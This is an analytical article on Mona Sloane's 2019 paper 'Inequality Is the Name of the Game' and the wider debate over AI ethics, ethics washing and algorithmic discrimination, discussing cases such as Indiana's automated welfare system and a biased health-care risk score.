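# Mona Sloane's "Inequality Is the Name of the Game" and the debate over technology ethics and social justice

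## How ethics became the answer to algorithmic harm, 2016–2019

Mona Sloane's *Inequality Is the Name of the Game* (2019) is a nine-page conference paper about algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when the use of an automated system leads to worse treatment of a social group, intentionally or not. By 2019 many governments and technology companies were responding to such harm with "ethics", in the form of principles, advisory boards, research units and software tools. Sloane called the enthusiasm for ethics a smokescreen for business as usual and proposed treating the harm as a matter of social inequality instead.

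Sloane is a sociologist of design and inequality with a doctorate from the London School of Economics. She is now an assistant professor of data science and media studies at the University of Virginia.

### Three books and a welfare system

Between 2016 and 2018, three American authors brought algorithmic discrimination to general readers. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil published *Weapons of Math Destruction* in 2016. In a talk that October at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, she argued that algorithms already influenced hiring and criminal sentencing, but outsiders could learn little about how they were built or used. She told the podcast 99% Invisible that people tend to trust results that look scientific, which makes a bad score almost impossible to appeal.

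Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) began with a Google search. In an extract published in *Time*, Noble recalls typing "black girls" in 2009 and getting a first page full of pornography, though the query contained no sexual term. Google later changed those results. Noble objected that the company kept fixing individual embarrassing results while disclaiming responsibility for what produced them.

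In *Automating Inequality* (2018), Virginia Eubanks described how Indiana automated its welfare system, replacing about 1,500 local caseworkers with online forms and regional call centres. In the autumn of 2008 a woman named Omega Young received a letter telling her to recertify for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. She had ovarian cancer, and phoned to say she was in hospital and would miss the appointment. The state cut her off anyway, for "failure to cooperate". As Eubanks recounted in NPR's *'Automating Inequality'*, Young lost her medication, her food stamps and her free transport to medical appointments, and could not pay her rent. She died on 1 March 2009, the day before she won her appeal.

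Indiana issued a million denials in the first three years, 54 per cent more than in the three years before. The figure needs some care because it counts all denials, not just mistaken ones, and a recession brings more applicants. Still, Young's case is hard to explain except as the system working as its designers had set it up. The governor eventually admitted that the experiment had failed and cancelled the contract, The Nation reported.

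In the Indiana case, a government had decided to put distance between poor people and the staff who knew them. Nobody had trained a model on skewed data, so the case does not look much like "bias" in the statistician's sense. The word better fits another of Eubanks's cases, in which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a model to predict child abuse based partly on repeated calls to the authorities about a family. Callers reported black and biracial families about three and a half times as often as white ones, so their prejudice entered the model. Eubanks told NPR that caseworkers discriminate too and that automation can help to limit this, but that the systems she studied "don't actually remove that bias, they simply move it".

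### Money, and ethics with it

These books appeared while governments were competing to invest in AI. Sloane listed some of the sums in *Making artificial intelligence socially just*, a July 2018 post for an LSE politics blog. Britain had a £1 billion "AI Sector Deal", with £300 million of private investment and £300 million of new government research money. France had pledged €1.5 billion of public funds up to 2022. The European Commission had pledged another €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2020, and expected total investment to reach at least €20 billion. Sloane observed that governments have always paid to get ahead in new industries, but they were now talking much more about ethics while doing it.

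The British deal included a new Centre for Data Ethics. DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, had opened an Ethics and Society research unit in late 2017. France made ethics central to its national AI strategy, Italy's digital agency ranked it as challenge number one, and Germany had issued ethical rules for automated driving. In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people, from nearly 500 applicants, to a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. According to the Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018), the group was to draft ethics guidelines on fairness, safety, transparency, the future of work and fundamental rights. Such documents multiplied quickly. By October 2019, a search for the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, described in the journal of FIfF, a German association of computing professionals, had found 109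 sets of guidelines from 95 bodies.

Companies also built software to counter bias. Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018) reported in *AI Now Report 2018* that four of the biggest AI firms had released or announced such tools within a year. IBM's AI Fairness 360 combined nine algorithms with a large set of metrics. Google had the What-If Tool, Microsoft had a package for training classifiers under a fairness constraint, and Facebook had an internal program called Fairness Flow. The consultancy Accenture offered to help clients "essentially eliminate the bias in algorithms".

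These tools are built around fairness metrics, which are statistical tests of whether a system's results or errors differ between groups. There are many such tests, and they conflict. One, calibration, requires that defendants with similar risk scores reoffend at the same rate in every group. Another, classification parity, requires the system to make errors at the same rate in every group.

Suppose a risk score is calibrated, so that in both group A and group B, 60 per cent of people with high scores and 20 per cent of people with low scores reoffend. Suppose also that half of group A scores high, but only a fifth of group B. Out of 100 people in A, 60 will not reoffend, and 20 of those 60 have high scores. Out of 100 people in B, 72 will not reoffend, and 8 of those 72 have high scores. People who will not reoffend therefore have a one-in-three chance of a high score in A and a one-in-nine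 chance in B. Except in special cases, such as when both groups reoffend at the same rate, no calibrated score can make these chances equal. Someone has to decide which kind of unfairness to accept, and a toolkit that includes both metrics leaves that decision to its user.

Whittaker and colleagues thought fairness metrics could usefully inform an argument about goals but were dangerous when used to certify a system as fair. They pointed out that a facial recognition system might work equally well on light and dark skin and still be unfair if the police used it mostly on people of colour.

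### Early doubts

Critics became suspicious of the ethics boom almost as soon as it began. Ethics washing means talking about ethics to deflect criticism or regulation without changing conduct. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, the technology policy scholar Wagner (2018) credited the term to a talk that Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge in May 2018. Wagner's example was a member of DeepMind's ethics team who, on a conference panel, repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved and blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. Wagner wanted to keep ethics initiatives but have them accept independent outside oversight and state what happens when their commitments conflict with the law.

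The European expert group soon provided a bigger example. Klöver and Fanta found in *No red lines* that 23 of its 52 members came from companies and only four were experts in ethics. One of these four, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, had worked with a colleague from the retailer Zalando on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, including the scoring of citizens and automated facial identification. Industry members pressed to remove the term, and the final guidelines of April 2019 contain neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". This account comes from the losing side, and the lobbyist whom another member named as a driving force declined to comment, but anyone can check the final wording. Metzinger accused companies of ethics washing, but he also called the guidelines "the best in the world on the subject" in an op-ed excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource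 Centre.

Whittaker and colleagues, writing from the AI Now Institute at New York University, titled a section of their December 2018 report "Why Ethics is Not Enough". They began by acknowledging that ethics codes give people a shared language and give outsiders a standard to hold companies to. Their main objection was about enforcement, and they used Google as their example. Earlier that year, Google's staff had protested against Project Maven, a contract to build AI for the Pentagon's drone surveillance. The chief executive responded with seven principles and a list of applications that Google would not pursue, including technologies that contravene human rights law. Google did not make clear who would oversee these commitments. Then journalists revealed that the company was quietly developing a censored search engine for China. By December it had neither cancelled the project nor explained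 how the principles allowed it.

The same section cites an experiment in which researchers told one group of engineers to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, when making decisions. They found no difference from a control group. This is one null result, and Whittaker and colleagues called the evidence preliminary. The Google episode seems to be stronger evidence because Google had written the promise itself. Whittaker and colleagues recommended external oversight alongside ethics.

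They had a second objection, to the outlook of the people who write such codes, and for this they relied on a close reading of the codes. Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, studied seven public statements issued between December 2015 and May 2018. They came from:

- the Partnership on AI, a body founded by the big technology firms
- OpenAI
- the Center for Humane Technology, founded by former Silicon Valley insiders
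- FATML, a research community working on fairness in machine learning
- the ethics board of Axon, a maker of police body cameras
- the academics behind the Montreal Declaration
- the human rights groups behind the Toronto Declaration

They used frame analysis, which examines what writers emphasize, what they leave out, and which solutions seem like common sense as a result. Greene annotated the statements and developed a set of themes, and the other two reviewed the themes and looked for places where the statements diverged.

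Greene and colleagues found that very different organizations agreed on a good deal. The organizations treated AI as a concern for all humanity, to be handled by technical and sometimes legal experts. They presented AI as inevitable, which left open the question of how to build it well. They examined design decisions closely but business decisions hardly at all. Axon's ethics board, for example, could not veto the company's plans. The Toronto Declaration came closest to a refusal, saying that companies "should consider not deploying" a system whose risk of discrimination is too high. Greene and colleagues concluded that the organizations' shared assumptions were closer to conventional business ethics than to movements for social justice. They also worried that companies were now listening to their critics but turning the criticism into something the critics might not recognize.

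Seven statements is a small sample, picked for prominence, and reading them cannot establish what anyone intended or later did, but it doesn't need to. If even a declaration drafted by human rights groups leaves out the option of not building a system, the omission can be explained without assuming bad faith.

### Sloane's five points

Sloane's LSE post, subtitled "why the current focus on ethics is not enough", came out before the AI Now report and the frame analysis. She acknowledged that "ethical AI" had become an umbrella for many proposals, from retraining workers to algorithm audits and stronger regulation. She set out five points for moving from ethical AI to socially just AI.

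Sloane began by asking for definitions. People were using "AI", "machine learning" and "automated systems" interchangeably, and "bias" had at least two meanings. In machine learning it means a systematic gap between the data and the population they are supposed to represent, while in law it means a decision-maker's leaning for or against a party. Sloane seems to have seen some value in ethics, because she wanted clear frameworks for both ethics and bias. She wanted them firm enough to act on, "particularly in human rights terms", and flexible enough to change with the technology.

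The later paper takes its title from the heading of the second point, "AI inequality is the name of the game". Sloane wrote that a focus on ethics and bias alone "does not necessitate an acknowledgement" of the history of unequal power that puts bias into data. This is a cautious claim that people who talk about ethics can leave that history out, not that they must or that they do so on purpose. The charge of a smokescreen came a year later. She described the inequalities as intersectional, meaning that disadvantages tied to factors such as race, gender and class combine, so that none can be fully understood alone. She also included problems that no fairness metric would measure: the harm that making the hardware does to workers and the environment, the concentration of expertise in a few countries, and the uneven effects of automation on jobs.

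Sloane's third demand was for more social scientists and the money to pay them. She argued that they were underrepresented on bodies such as the European expert group, and that adding moral philosophers to engineers would not fill the gap, because ethics is something people do and not a concept to code into a machine. As a sociologist, she has an obvious stake in this demand. But the Indiana case fairly supports her argument, because the failure there was in the relationship between a welfare office and its clients, which is the kind of thing qualitative researchers study.

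Sloane's fourth point addressed the "black box" problem, which is that nobody can say exactly how a neural network reached a given output. She reasoned that if the model is so hard to explain, the data must matter more, so transparency should extend to data. This reasoning is a bit quick, since someone can know what data went into a network without knowing what the network did with it. But data transparency is worth having even without that argument. She also asked for public education in the politics of AI as well as its mechanics, and for regulation by an impartial body.

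Sloane's last point was that the questions AI had brought to public attention, about power, democracy and inequality, would outlast the excitement over it. She cited critics who expected that excitement to cool soon into an "AI winter", which did not come. She urged readers to "co-opt the AI discourse" to keep pressing those questions, and later named a public speaker series Co-Opting AI.

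## The 2019 paper's argument, step by step

Sloane presented *Inequality Is the Name of the Game* at the second Weizenbaum Conference in Berlin on 16 and 17 May 2019. The theme was "Challenges of Digital Inequality", and about 200 people took part, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Impressions from the Weizenbaum Conference 2019* (2019). The paper passed peer review and, as Sloane's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) records, won the best paper award.

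Sloane had been making the charge for some months. In December 2018, five months after the LSE post, she gave a talk in Cologne called "Ethics is a Smokescreen". She gave a similar keynote in Tübingen the day before the Berlin conference opened. In June she published an essay making the same argument in a German daily, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. Its English title is *Intelligent machines behind ethical smoke walls*.

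### The smokescreen

In the paper's abstract, Sloane calls the hype around ethics as a "panacea" for algorithmic discrimination "a smokescreen for carrying on with business as usual". She objects to the hype and to the idea of a cure-all, so a reader could agree with her and still want ethics codes as one measure among several.

Sloane starts by surveying public debate about digital innovation, new technology policy, government funding and the industry worldwide, and argues that "ethical" considerations were becoming the organizing theme in each. She then divides the trend into policy approaches and technological approaches. The abstract contains no examples of either, but among the initiatives of 2018, national AI strategies and the European expert group belong to policy, and bias toolkits like IBM's belong to technology.

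Sloane also criticized "moral machines", the idea of building moral judgement into a machine, in her Tübingen lecture, *Co-Opt AI! Charting the emerging field of AI, ethics and social justice* (2019). The best-known attempt to gather material for this was an online game called the Moral Machine. Edmond Awad and colleagues used it to ask people around the world whom a driverless car should spare when a crash is unavoidable, and they collected about 40 million decisions. Players could choose between an old pedestrian and a young one. A sociologist of inequality would probably start with who lives beside the fast roads, which the game could not address.

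Sloane's objection applies to both ethics boards and debiasing algorithms, though they involve very different work, because people can run either one without asking how the groups concerned became unequal.

### From leaving something out to covering something up

Laid out as steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Algorithmic discrimination grows out of social inequality, the lasting, patterned distribution of resources, power and recognition between social groups.
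2. The ethics trend leaves that inequality out, in its policy form and in its technological form.
3. Ethics therefore cannot cure algorithmic discrimination.
4. The enthusiasm for ethics helps companies and governments to carry on as before.

Greene and colleagues' frame analysis gives some support to the claim that ethics leaves inequality out, at least in the seven statements they read. If that claim holds, it is reasonable to conclude that ethics will not cure the discrimination. The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, though, because a remedy can work without reaching the cause, as glasses do for poor eyesight.

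The charge that ethics is a smokescreen for business as usual needs more evidence than a charge of omission. A history course can leave out the Ottoman Empire without serving anyone's interest in hiding it, but a smokescreen hides something, usually on purpose. To show that companies use ethics this way deliberately, a critic needs evidence about their motives. To show only that ethics has this effect, whatever anyone intended, a critic needs evidence that legislators or campaigners would have done more if the talk of ethics had not distracted or satisfied them.

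There is some evidence about companies' motives. Industry members of the European expert group pressed to remove the term "red lines", and Google went on developing a censored search engine after publishing principles that seemed to rule it out. In December 2019 The Intercept (2019) described how companies steered the debate towards voluntary principles. By its account, Microsoft published its principles in January 2018, Facebook announced its ethical commitment and bias tool in May, Google published its "responsible practices" in June, and IBM announced its toolkit in September. In January 2019 Facebook gave $7.5 million to create an AI ethics centre in Munich, and in March Amazon co-sponsored a $20 million programme on fairness in AI with the US National Science Foundation.

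Those dates fit a campaign to head off legislation, but they also fit companies reacting to embarrassing criticism and copying one another. Evidence about effects is even harder to find. The European Commission appointed its ethics group in 2018 and proposed a binding law on AI in 2021, so ethics guidelines did not prevent regulation there. They might have delayed or softened the law, but there is no way to know what would have happened without them.

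In 2020, the Munich ethics institute founded with Facebook's money gave $39,800 to a project on the local governance of AI during the pandemic, with Sloane as one of the investigators. Germany's research ministry gave her €224,600 that year to study ethics in German AI start-ups. These grants are at least mild evidence that money for ethics also pays people who want to examine what talk of ethics hides, though someone convinced that ethics is a smokescreen could say that this is how companies and governments absorb their critics.

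On this evidence, the smokescreen charge looks plausible for certain companies at certain times but unproven for the trend as a whole. It also differs from the charge of depoliticization, which means presenting a conflict over power or resources as a technical or moral problem that experts can settle. Sloane does not use the word "depoliticization" in her abstract. It appears in a later discussion, in which van Maanen (2022) interprets her paper.

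### Three pillars and three steps

After arguing against ethics as the frame, Sloane offers "three pillars for a sociological framework" that would treat algorithmic harm as a matter of social inequality. The pillars draw on research into data classification, human agency in design, and intersectional inequality. The abstract names these fields but no authors. Related work shows what each field can contribute.

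Before a machine can learn to sort people into categories, somebody has to decide which categories exist and what counts as belonging to them. In Indiana, a missed appointment counted as "failure to cooperate", whatever the reason. If the designers of software that recognizes gender from faces allow only two categories, the software will misclassify a person who belongs to neither, and training it on more photographs will not help. Os Keyes made this kind of criticism in a 2018 paper that Sloane and Moss cite in their August 2019 article, *AI's social sciences deficit*. They also cite *Sorting Things Out*, Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's standard study of classification and its consequences, whose cases include the racial categories of apartheid South Africa.

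Sloane's newspaper essay suggests why a sociologist would put classification first. In it, she wrote that automated decisions can do "real and symbolic" violence to groups that are often already disadvantaged. Symbolic violence is Pierre Bourdieu's term for domination through categories and judgements that even the dominated come to accept as natural. Someone given a wrong score can lose a benefit, and the category they are put in can also lead everyone, including them, to believe they are a certain sort of claimant.

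The pillar on human agency in design is closest to Sloane's earlier research, which was about designers and had little to do with computers. She had studied public lighting, and in 2016 wrote a *Guardian* article titled "Darkness is a luxury not granted to Britain's council estates". Somebody chooses how bright street lamps are and where they stand, within a budget and with some idea of who lives there. Designers make similar choices when they build a risk score, and to say that they have agency is to deny that the score simply emerged from the data.

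A pillar called "human agency" could easily lead back to a search for bad actors, a problem Anna Lauren Hoffmann described in *Where fairness fails* (2019), published three days before the conference. Hoffmann argued that American discrimination law focuses on blameworthy individuals and leaves aside the social conditions in which they act. People who study unfair algorithms often do the same when they blame the "blindspots" of a design team. In Hoffmann's view, blaming "bad data" or "bad algorithms" instead does not help much, because the search is still for one faulty part. Sloane seems to have seen this problem, because in the Tübingen abstract she connects AI discrimination to "the social organisation of AI design", which places agency in firms, professions and working routines as well as in individual programmers.

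Discussions of intersectional inequality usually start with the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, whose work Hoffmann summarizes. Crenshaw found that black women were losing employment discrimination cases partly because courts compared them with black men when the claim was about race and with white women when it was about gender. Each comparison group had an advantage that black women lacked, so neither comparison showed the harm specific to black women.

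Fairness metrics can fail in the same way. Suppose a hiring system assesses 100 qualified people from each of four groups, and wrongly rejects 30 black women, 10 black men, 10 white women and 30 white men. That is 40 out of 200 for black applicants, white applicants, women and men alike. Separate tests by race and by gender would therefore show no disparity, although a qualified black woman is three times as likely to be rejected as a qualified black man.

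The obvious engineering answer is to test the four groups separately. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did something like this in 2018 with three commercial systems that guessed gender from photographs. The error rate reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. So intersectionality can improve a fairness metric without replacing it. But Hoffmann wanted more than finer subgroups. She also objected to looking only at disadvantage, because this ignores how the same arrangements produce advantage for other people.

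The three pillars help to explain how a harm comes about, but not which inequalities are wrong. A sociologist who wants to call a harm unjust also needs a moral standard, and "social justice", which Sloane wants to put at the centre, is one. Her contrast between inequality and ethics is therefore a stronger objection to the ethics of company principles and toolkits than to ethics as philosophers understand it, which has always included justice.

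Sloane ends with "three pragmatic steps" for putting social justice at the centre of technology policy and computer science education. The abstract does not name the steps, and they cannot be reliably inferred from the five points in the LSE post. The focus on policy and education fits the rest of the argument. If the problem lies in how societies organize design work, it makes sense to start with the people who write the rules and those who train the designers. Sloane also addressed practice in the Tübingen lecture, considering which tools from social science machine learning practitioners might need.

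### The pillars applied to a health-care algorithm

In October 2019, five months after the Berlin conference, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* in *Science*. Sloane's paper predates the study, so the example is not hers, but it is a good test of her pillars because the study describes both a discriminatory system and an attempt to repair it.

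American hospitals and insurers use software to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help, such as attention from dedicated nurses. Obermeyer and colleagues examined one widely used product using the records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score, and a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified the patient for extra help. At that threshold, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so black patients had to be sicker, on average, to get the same score.

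The software's makers wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but they trained it to predict cost, without using race as an input. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so predicted cost understated black patients' medical need. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a programme that chose equally sick patients regardless of race, the black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7 per cent to 46.5 per cent.

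The score was close to calibrated for cost, meaning that Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same amount. Anyone who had checked the software's predictions against its own target would therefore have found little wrong. The system accurately reproduced an existing disparity, a kind of discrimination that, as Hoffmann reports, the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst describe as data mining going "right".

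Of Sloane's pillars, classification explains the most. The key decision was to treat "expensive patient" as equivalent to "sick patient", and the two categories differ wherever people who need care do not get it. Agency in design adds that somebody made this choice, and for ordinary reasons, since cost data are plentiful and tidy and the organizations buying the software care about cost. A code of ethics telling the designers to be fair might not have helped, because they could have measured the wrong thing in good faith. Intersectional inequality mostly raises further questions, such as whether poor black women fared worse than the average for black patients. The main comparison, between black and white patients, leaves that open.

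The pillars also draw attention to the reasons for the lower spending, which lie outside the software and long predate it. Obermeyer and colleagues discussed obstacles such as poverty and transport, and black patients' lower trust in the health system.

The case so far fits Sloane's argument well, but the repair fits it less well. Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in national data on 3.7 million patients. Together they replaced cost with a measure that combined health and cost, and the excess illness among black patients at a given score fell by 84 per cent. The fix was technical and did not require reforming American health care first. It could matter a good deal to a patient who needs a nurse, though a critic of technological approaches might expect such a fix to achieve little.

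The repair did depend on someone asking what "need" meant, the kind of question the classification pillar covers, and noticing that cost was a poor measure of it. It also left the unequal spending untouched. This favours a modest version of Sloane's position, in which engineers learn what to repair from the study of inequality and repair is still worth doing. It counts against any version in which technical work is only part of the smokescreen.

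### AI's social sciences deficit

Sloane wrote her next academic publication on the subject, *AI's social sciences deficit*, with Emanuel Moss, who also worked on the critique of ethics in Silicon Valley. This two-page comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* was more constructive. Sloane and Moss addressed engineers directly and told them to recruit experts from a broad range of social sciences, including those that use qualitative methods such as long interviews and observation.

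Sloane and Moss observed that technologists were already turning to social scientists for help with harmful or biased AI, either through a focus on ethics or safety or in order to develop AI "aligned with human values". Safety work tries to prevent AI systems from causing harm that their designers did not intend, and alignment work tries to make systems pursue what people actually want. Sloane and Moss objected that technologists were drawing on too narrow a part of social science, but they did not reject either aim in the passages that circulated most widely.

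They cite, for example, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, an essay that Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell of OpenAI published in February 2019. In a passage quoted in the link post *OpenAI on why we need social scientists*, Irving and Askell wrote that many uncertainties about alignment concern human rationality, emotion and biases, and "can only be answered by experiment". One proposal was to have two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Its success depends partly on how well people judge such debates. Irving and Askell suggested testing this straight away with human debaters in place of the AI systems, so that the research would not have to wait for better AI.

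Sloane and Moss called it "misguided" to frame social issues only in quantitative ways that let researchers measure them in laboratories or thought experiments. "AI does not fail people in a lab", they wrote; it fails them in real life. This is hard to fault as a criticism of how companies tested products already in use. Omega Young's trouble began with a letter about an appointment she could not keep, and a laboratory study of the online forms would probably have missed it.

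The point is weaker against Irving and Askell. They were asking whether a method could work before anyone relied on it, and an experiment is a sensible way to find out. Interviews and fieldwork would be more useful for questions that are taken as settled in the experiment, such as whose judgement the system should learn from and who chooses the judges.

Sloane and Moss also conflated quantitative research with research detached from real social settings. Obermeyer and colleagues' study, published two months later, was quantitative and dealt with real patients in a hospital. Counting exposed the discrimination, because a doctor or an ethnographer watching one patient at a time would have struggled to notice that black patients needed an extra chronic condition to reach the same score. Fieldwork could then help explain why the hospital had spent less on them.

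## Does talk of ethics hide politics? The dispute since 2019

In 2016 Amazon used a data-driven system to choose which American neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery. The company said it based its choices on cost and efficiency, but white residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live in a qualifying area, as the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recounts in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025). How much a retailer should spend to offset a long history of segregated housing is a question about who gets what, and people with different interests will answer it differently.

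City politicians complained, and within weeks Amazon extended the service to excluded districts of Boston, New York and Chicago. Amazon could instead have handled this as a matter of ethics, by writing a principle and asking a team to adjust the system. That would have depoliticized the issue if people had stopped asking who should pay.

### From a quarrel to a design task

In *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, gives one of the fullest accounts of how ethics could take the politics out of such a case. He starts with the vagueness of ethical principles. He cites a 2019 count of 84 sets of AI guidelines, more than a third of them from the United States and Britain and none from Africa or South America. The guidelines shared the same few values, such as transparency, fairness and privacy. Green finds this agreement "almost eerie",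 since the ethics boom grew out of bitter disagreements. Microsoft's principle that AI systems "should treat all people fairly" is so vague that both sides of the Amazon quarrel could accept it. One side would take it to mean applying the same cost rule to every neighbourhood, and the other would take it to mean giving every neighbourhood the same service.

Companies then choose the reading that suits their business. Green draws on fieldwork in Silicon Valley by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss (Sloane's frequent co-author) and danah boyd, who found staff looking for ethical practices "which the organization is *not yet doing* but is *capable of doing*". That is a sensible way to get something done, but it rules out anything that threatens the main source of revenue. A LinkedIn engineer defended fairness by arguing that bias eventually limits the number of users, but this argument fails when excluding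 people is cheaper than serving them.

Green's starkest example is Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, who led its ethical AI team with Meg Mitchell. Google had objected to a paper the two wrote with colleagues on the harms of large language models, which were central to its business. It later dismissed Mitchell too.

Lastly, technology ethics focuses on the people who design systems. Courses, oaths and toolkits help an engineer decide how to build something, but the engineer rarely decides whether to build it. An engineer told to make Amazon's delivery map fairer can change a variable, but probably not the delivery budget. Managers can also keep a controversial project secret from most of their staff, and engineers who protest often resign. Green thinks organized workers and outside pressure deserve more of the credit for improvements.

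Together, these factors could plausibly turn a public quarrel into a task for a design team. The vagueness matters least, because a principle that has no effect might leave the politics unchanged.

Some evidence suggests that ethics codes have little effect on designers. In the 2018 experiment that Whittaker and colleagues cited, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 11 short ethical scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Reminding participants of a professional code made no difference. A study of this size could miss a small effect, though, and answering a scenario is different from standing up to a manager. More importantly, a code that does not influence developers might still reassure legislators, whom the experiment did not study.

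Rodrigo Ochigame's article in The Intercept is more useful to a critic. Ochigame, then a graduate student at MIT, had worked in the AI ethics group of Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab. The article appeared in December 2019, after the press revealed that the lab had taken secret funding from Jeffrey Epstein. Ochigame distinguished three legal possibilities for any technology: no law, a moderate law requiring technical adjustments that cost companies little, and a restrictive law that curbs or bans its use. Ochigame argued that companies favour the first two, and that talk of "ethical AI" helps to limit the choice to those.

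This is a better version of the smokescreen charge because it predicts weak law as well as no law, so the existence of a European AI law does not refute it. But that law bans some uses outright, including certain kinds of social scoring, and scoring citizens had been one of Metzinger's abandoned "red lines". On that subject at least, the ethics guidelines did not stop a restrictive law.

Ochigame also wrote from experience, as the group had worked with the Partnership on AI. According to Ochigame, the Partnership's recommendations on criminal justice "aligned consistently with the corporate agenda" and reduced political questions about the justice system to technical ones. This is direct testimony of depoliticization, although it comes from one person and covers a few organizations.

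Green describes the argument that followed. Some readers thought Ochigame had overlooked the many scholars and activists who exposed harms and campaigned for laws. But Safiya Noble, one of the best known of those scholars, called the article "all the way correct", and the sociologist Ruha Benjamin said that "many of us don't frame our work as 'ethical AI'". The two sides partly disagreed about what "AI ethics" means. Ochigame's charge is plainly too broad if the term includes the work of Noble and Benjamin, but if it means the industry's programme, then AI ethics is a corporate project almost by definition.

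Green concludes that technology ethics is a "terrain of contestation". People rarely dispute that technology should be ethical, but they fight over what that requires and who gets to decide. In spring 2019, for example, Google announced an outside advisory council on responsible AI. Bietti (2021), in the special issue *Technology Ethics in Action*, recounts that 2,556 Google workers petitioned to remove one member over her opposition to LGBT rights, and that the company withdrew the whole council about a week after announcing it. The council had started a political fight, but only among a limited set of people, since Google's employees had some leverage and the people its systems would affect had very little. Talk of ethics seems to have shaped who could take part in the conflict more than it hid the conflict.

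### Ethics bashing

Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, thinks some of the critics have overreached. She drafted her objection in December 2019, published it as *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) and expanded it the following year. By "ethics bashing" she means trivializing ethics and moral philosophy in response to their misuse. Critics do this when they treat ethics as the opposite of law or justice, or judge moral reasoning by what goes on inside a company's ethics board.

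Bietti argues that serious moral reasoning leads to the conclusion that corporate ethics efforts are "by and large wrong". She faults both companies and their critics for treating ethics only as a means to an end, when it is also a way of finding out what one ought to think.

Bietti illustrates this with surveillance, which people oppose for different reasons. Someone who worries that being watched discourages people from developing as individuals might accept data collection that opens up worthwhile opportunities, provided everyone shares in them. Someone who worries about harm might be satisfied with rules that reduce discriminatory effects. Someone who thinks covert surveillance disrespects people may want to ban nearly all of it. All three could sign the same statement of principle on privacy, but if they argued about their moral reasons, they would find that they want different laws.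 The argument would reveal their political disagreement rather than hide it.

Bietti is less persuasive when she recommends philosophy as a way to build common ground. People whom a system has harmed may reasonably prefer winning to reaching agreement. She does accept that people enter philosophical discussions with unequal chances of being heard, and that anyone organizing them should deal with this first.

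Her objection matters for anyone who wants to replace ethics with the study of inequality, because calling an inequality unjust is already a moral judgement. Suppose a country has too little vaccine in a pandemic. It can vaccinate either the oldest people first or the most socially active. By one estimate for COVID-19, starting with the most socially active would have saved far more lives. Either policy treats groups unequally. A sociologist can find out who got the vaccine and why, but choosing between the policies also requires a moral judgement about what a society owes its frailest members.

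This criticism applies to the wording of Sloane's paper. The abstract offers social inequality "rather than ethics" and then ends with steps towards social justice. Sloane was more careful in her 2018 LSE post, where she wanted social scientists to work alongside moral philosophers.

Bietti could also accept Sloane's view of ethics as something people do, because Bietti herself says that policymakers and engineers engage in moral theorizing all the time. But describing what people do in the name of ethics will not show which practices are right. Sloane's argument still holds if "ethics" means the principles and toolkits she was criticizing, but a cruder critic who thinks that moral reasoning itself hides politics has no good reply to Bietti.

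### Cases, questions and politics

In *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, Gijs van Maanen (2022) counts Bietti among the optimists who want to rescue ethics, but cites Sloane as someone who would replace it with science and technology studies, the field that examines how societies and technologies shape each other.

This is only partly fair. The word "replace" matches "rather than ethics" in Sloane's abstract. "Science and technology studies" fits her pillars on data classification and on agency in design, but not intersectionality, which came from black feminist thought and legal scholarship. Sloane and Moss soon urged technologists to make full use of the social sciences, a much wider field than science and technology studies. Van Maanen describes Sloane more accurately towards the end of his essay, where he lists her among several authors calling for a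 more political approach.

He asks why companies found ethics so easy to misuse, and he blames the habit of starting from principles. One of his examples is a paper by Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, which says there are too many lists of AI principles, compares six of them and proposes a new one.

As an alternative, he looks to casuistry, the old practice of reasoning from particular cases. The philosophers Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin served in the 1970s on an American commission on protecting human research subjects. Its members came from very different backgrounds, yet they could usually agree on what to do in a specific case. They disagreed when they had to explain which principles justified the decision.

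Van Maanen adds a political element from the philosopher Raymond Geuss, who distrusts "what ought I to do?" as a starting point because it assumes an individual with a free choice and the power to act on it. Van Maanen would begin instead with these questions:

- Who does, or could do, what to whom, and for whose benefit?
- When is the right moment to act?
- What makes a course of action seem legitimate to the people involved?
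- With whom should one work on the answers?

In the Amazon case they would lead quickly to the residents left off the map, the politicians who could speak for them, and the company's claim that a cost rule is neutral. Van Maanen also wants stories of people who changed something, such as the Google walkout of 2018. He calls these stories exemplars, and they show people doing what a principle only prescribes.

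These questions are useful, though knowing who benefits does not settle whether they should. His case against principles is also weaker than it looks. The commission he admires for agreeing on cases is best known for the Belmont Report of 1979, which set out three principles for research on human subjects. So people who reason well about cases may still want principles, perhaps to explain their decisions to those who took no part in them.

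Van Maanen would replace the label "ethics" with "politics", partly because he thinks companies would find the new label harder to absorb into their public relations. This seems optimistic, since companies employ lobbyists and are used to politics, and Sloane herself was warning about "participation-washing" by 2020.

### Ethics in German start-ups

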